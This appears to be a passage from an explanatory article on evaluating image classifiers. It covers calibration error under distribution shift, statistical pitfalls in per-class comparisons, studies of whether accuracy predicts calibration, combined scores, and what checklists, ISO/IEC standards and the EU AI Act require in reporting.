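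Temperatures fitted on clean images often fail to calibrate a classifier under shift, and refitting them on the shifted test set hides this failure. Suppose that with temperatures fitted on clean images, P has an ECE of 0.10 in fog and Q has 0.04. Refitting both temperatures on the foggy test images might lower P's ECE to 0.01 and Q's to 0.03, which reverses their order. But a driver who meets fog for the first time has a classifier that still uses the clean-image temperature, so Q is better calibrated in that situation. If labeled foggy images will be available before deployment, the tester can fit the temperatures on some of them, test on the rest, and report the result separately.

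**Comparing ECE across test sets of different sizes.** A higher ECE on a smaller test set does not necessarily mean worse calibration. For example, a classifier might have an ECE of 0.03 on 10,000 clean images and 0.05 on 500 shifted ones. The noise floors for test sets of these sizes can be about 0.01 and 0.055, in which case the ECE is clear evidence of miscalibration on the clean images but not on the shifted ones.

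The number of groups matters for the same reason. Tao and colleagues found that ECE after temperature scaling about doubled with 100 groups and rose fivefold with 500. ECE before scaling changed less, probably because real miscalibration made up a larger share of it.

**Picking the worst class after seeing the results.** Trucks have the lowest accuracy under noise in the sample table, at 72%. If all four classes had the same true accuracy of 74.7%, the lowest measured value would still average about 71%. Suppose this is the case, and the developer gives trucks extra weight in training and tests the new version on fresh images. Measured accuracy on trucks would rise by nearly three points on average even if the extra weight had no effect, so the change would seem to have worked.

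One safeguard is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With four classes, a 5% test becomes a 1.25% test for each class. Accuracy on trucks under noise is less than one standard error below the overall accuracy, which is far from significant at this level. Accuracy on vans under blur is about nine standard errors below it, which is clearly significant. With hundreds of classes, this correction can miss real faults. Controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged classes that are false alarms, is less strict. The ISO/IEC specification covers both methods.

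### Do the extra measures only repeat accuracy?

Accuracy would be enough to rank classifiers if more accurate ones were always better calibrated and had more even accuracy across classes. The best support for relying on accuracy alone comes from Tao and colleagues, who studied 39,234 architectures, each trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet, for a total of 117,702 networks.

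Their main robustness test used 6,466 of the architectures on CIFAR-10. Among the 1,000 most accurate, the ranking by ECE correlated strongly with the ranking by accuracy and with accuracy under corruption and attack. A tester choosing between good networks of this kind could therefore guess from accuracy which one is better calibrated.

The relationship mostly disappeared when the researchers included weaker networks. Among the 4,000 most accurate networks, ECE still correlated with accuracy under PGD, but not with clean accuracy or accuracy on snowy images. The ECE rankings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were also only weakly correlated, and among the 1,000 most accurate networks, the rankings on CIFAR-10 and the reduced ImageNet were negatively correlated.

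*Beyond Accuracy*, which compares 326 ImageNet models on nine qualities, gives less support to the objection. Calibration error had no statistically significant rank correlation with accuracy. It had one with only three other qualities: accuracy on images from other domains relative to clean accuracy, balance between classes, and reliance on shape over texture. With 326 models, a rank correlation larger than about 0.11 in either direction would normally be significant, so accuracy barely predicts which of these models is better calibrated.

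The difference between the two studies probably comes from the choice of models. Tao and colleagues took theirs from NATS-Bench, an existing collection of trained networks that differ mainly in structure and size. The 326 ImageNet models also differ in training data and method, both of which can change confidence without changing accuracy much. For example, the ImageNet study compared 19 models with versions trained by a newer recipe called A2. Average accuracy was 0.79 with the standard recipe and 0.80 with A2, but the calibration error fell from 0.0044 to 0.0026 and class balance fell from 0.78 to 0.75. (These calibration errors are much smaller than ordinary ECEs because they combine ECE with an average over 1,000 classes, most of which get probabilities near zero.)

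Class balance adds less information beyond accuracy, since the two correlated strongly across the 326 models. The correlation is partly arithmetic. If the average class accuracy is $A$, the standard deviation between classes can't exceed $\sqrt{A(1-A)}$, which is 0.40 at 80% accuracy and 0.30 at 90%, so class accuracies have less room to vary in very accurate models.

Vision-language models are an exception, with lower accuracy than comparable standard models (0.74 against 0.81) but higher class balance (0.90 against 0.79). Their accuracy may not be more even across classes, because the class balance score is the geometric mean of two parts, one for class accuracies and one for the average probability given to each true class. A model that is equally unsure about every class gets the full 1.0 on the second part, so a score of 0.81 on the first is enough to reach 0.90 overall. The vision-language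 models' calibration error was also nearly eight times as high, so unusual confidences could explain much of their advantage in class balance. Reporting class accuracies directly avoids this ambiguity.

Both studies measured calibration on clean images, so they don't show whether accuracy in fog predicts calibration in fog. Even if the two rankings correlated perfectly, an operator still wouldn't know how large the signed gap between confidence and accuracy is, how many errors pass a confidence threshold, or which class fails. Accuracy may be enough to choose between similar networks, but an operator who acts on the confidences needs the other measures.

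### Cost, selective reporting and too many numbers

The extra measures take little computing time. Once a tester has saved the probabilities, a few thousand resamples of 900 images take seconds. Labeling images from a new source takes longer, as does running additional attacks designed to pass a threshold or to change only confidence. A small project might reasonably run those attacks only if its system uses confidence to make decisions.

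When records are poor, rebuilding a classifier can take longer than testing it. Carlini and colleagues mention an analysis of defenses from a 2018 conference in which the researchers spent five times longer rebuilding the defenses than testing them. Saved predictions let others compute a classifier's ECE or confusion matrix without rebuilding it, but trying a new attack still requires the model.

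A stronger objection is that reporting more measures makes selective reporting easier. Eight measures under the 75 conditions of ImageNet-C give 600 numbers, and a developer can usually find some that favor a new method. Reporting only accuracy leaves less choice, but a developer can still leave out conditions. The list written at the start of the procedure limits selective reporting, especially if the developer publishes it before the test. Releasing the saved predictions lets readers compute whatever the report omitted.

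A reader can't take in 600 numbers, but many of them are redundant. Tao and colleagues found that ECE, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov measure, the Brier score and log loss ranked networks in broadly similar ways, so a report doesn't need all four. Class-by-class measures agreed less with the others, and one that used equal-size groups correlated negatively with them on the reduced ImageNet. They concluded that this version may be unreliable, because with 120 classes most of the probabilities it averages are close to zero.

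Another response is to combine everything in one score. Tao and colleagues propose the Harmonic Calibration Score, which in its balanced form is

$$\text{HCS}=\frac{2\,a\,(1-\text{ECE})}{a+(1-\text{ECE})}$$

where $a$ is accuracy. A classifier with 80% accuracy and an ECE of 0.09 scores 0.85, and so does one with 75% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02. The first is better for a user who ignores the confidences, and the second may be better for one who relies on them, but the score treats them as equal.

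*Beyond Accuracy* combines its nine qualities by measuring how many standard deviations a model is from the average on each and taking a weighted mean. The ranking hardly changed when the researchers estimated the averages and standard deviations from random subsets of 100 models. But it depends on the weights, and doubling the weight of class balance made models from the Hiera family dominate the top five. ResNet-50 ranks 214th overall, although its calibration error of 0.0021 is about half that of the top model, EVA02.

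A short table is more useful to most readers than a combined score. For each condition, it can give the accuracy, the signed gap, the error rate at the operating threshold, and the worst class with its accuracy. For fog in the sample table, these are 77%, +0.10, 12%, and vans and buses at 68%. The other measures and the full confusion matrices can go in an appendix.

### What checklists, standards and law ask for

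Common practice requires less than this. In their 2019 checklist, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting clean accuracy and a curve of attack success against budget, plus a curve showing how the choice of threshold affects results for classifiers that may decline to answer. They also ask testers to describe every attack with its settings, say whether it was targeted, and combine attacks image by image. The checklist includes neither calibration nor a confusion matrix. Carlini and colleagues call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation and warn against following them mechanically.

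RobustBench's standard software call returns only clean and robust accuracy. ISO/IEC TS 4213 goes further on class errors by including the confusion matrix, precision and recall among the basic elements for computing performance. ISO/IEC warn that accuracy alone can be inappropriate, for example when one class dominates the training data and the classifier tends to predict it. The specification also has clauses on significance tests and reporting, but none of its clause headings mentions calibration.

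A full international standard is due to replace the specification. ISO/IEC registered the draft on May 29, 2026, and national standards bodies are now reviewing it in the enquiry phase. According to the ISO/IEC summary, the new standard will also cover regression, clustering and recommendation.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to declare levels of accuracy and "the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The article does not mention calibration or the confusion matrix, or specify which metrics are relevant. It also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. For classification, the appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* guide refers providers to TS 4213 for an overview of possible metrics.

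A neighboring article comes closer to requiring a table with separate conditions. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what the instructions must contain, including foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy and robustness. Where appropriate, providers must also give the system's performance for specific groups of people. Performance by group doesn't show accuracy by class, since a medical classifier can do equally well for men and women and still miss one disease. Where applicable, the instructions must help users interpret the output. If the output includes a probability, calibration would be an obvious thing to report, but the text doesn't mention it.

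These duties do not apply yet. In 2026 the European Union postponed them from August 2, 2026, partly because the supporting standards were late. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes biometrics, and from August 2, 2028 to systems covered by EU product-safety law.
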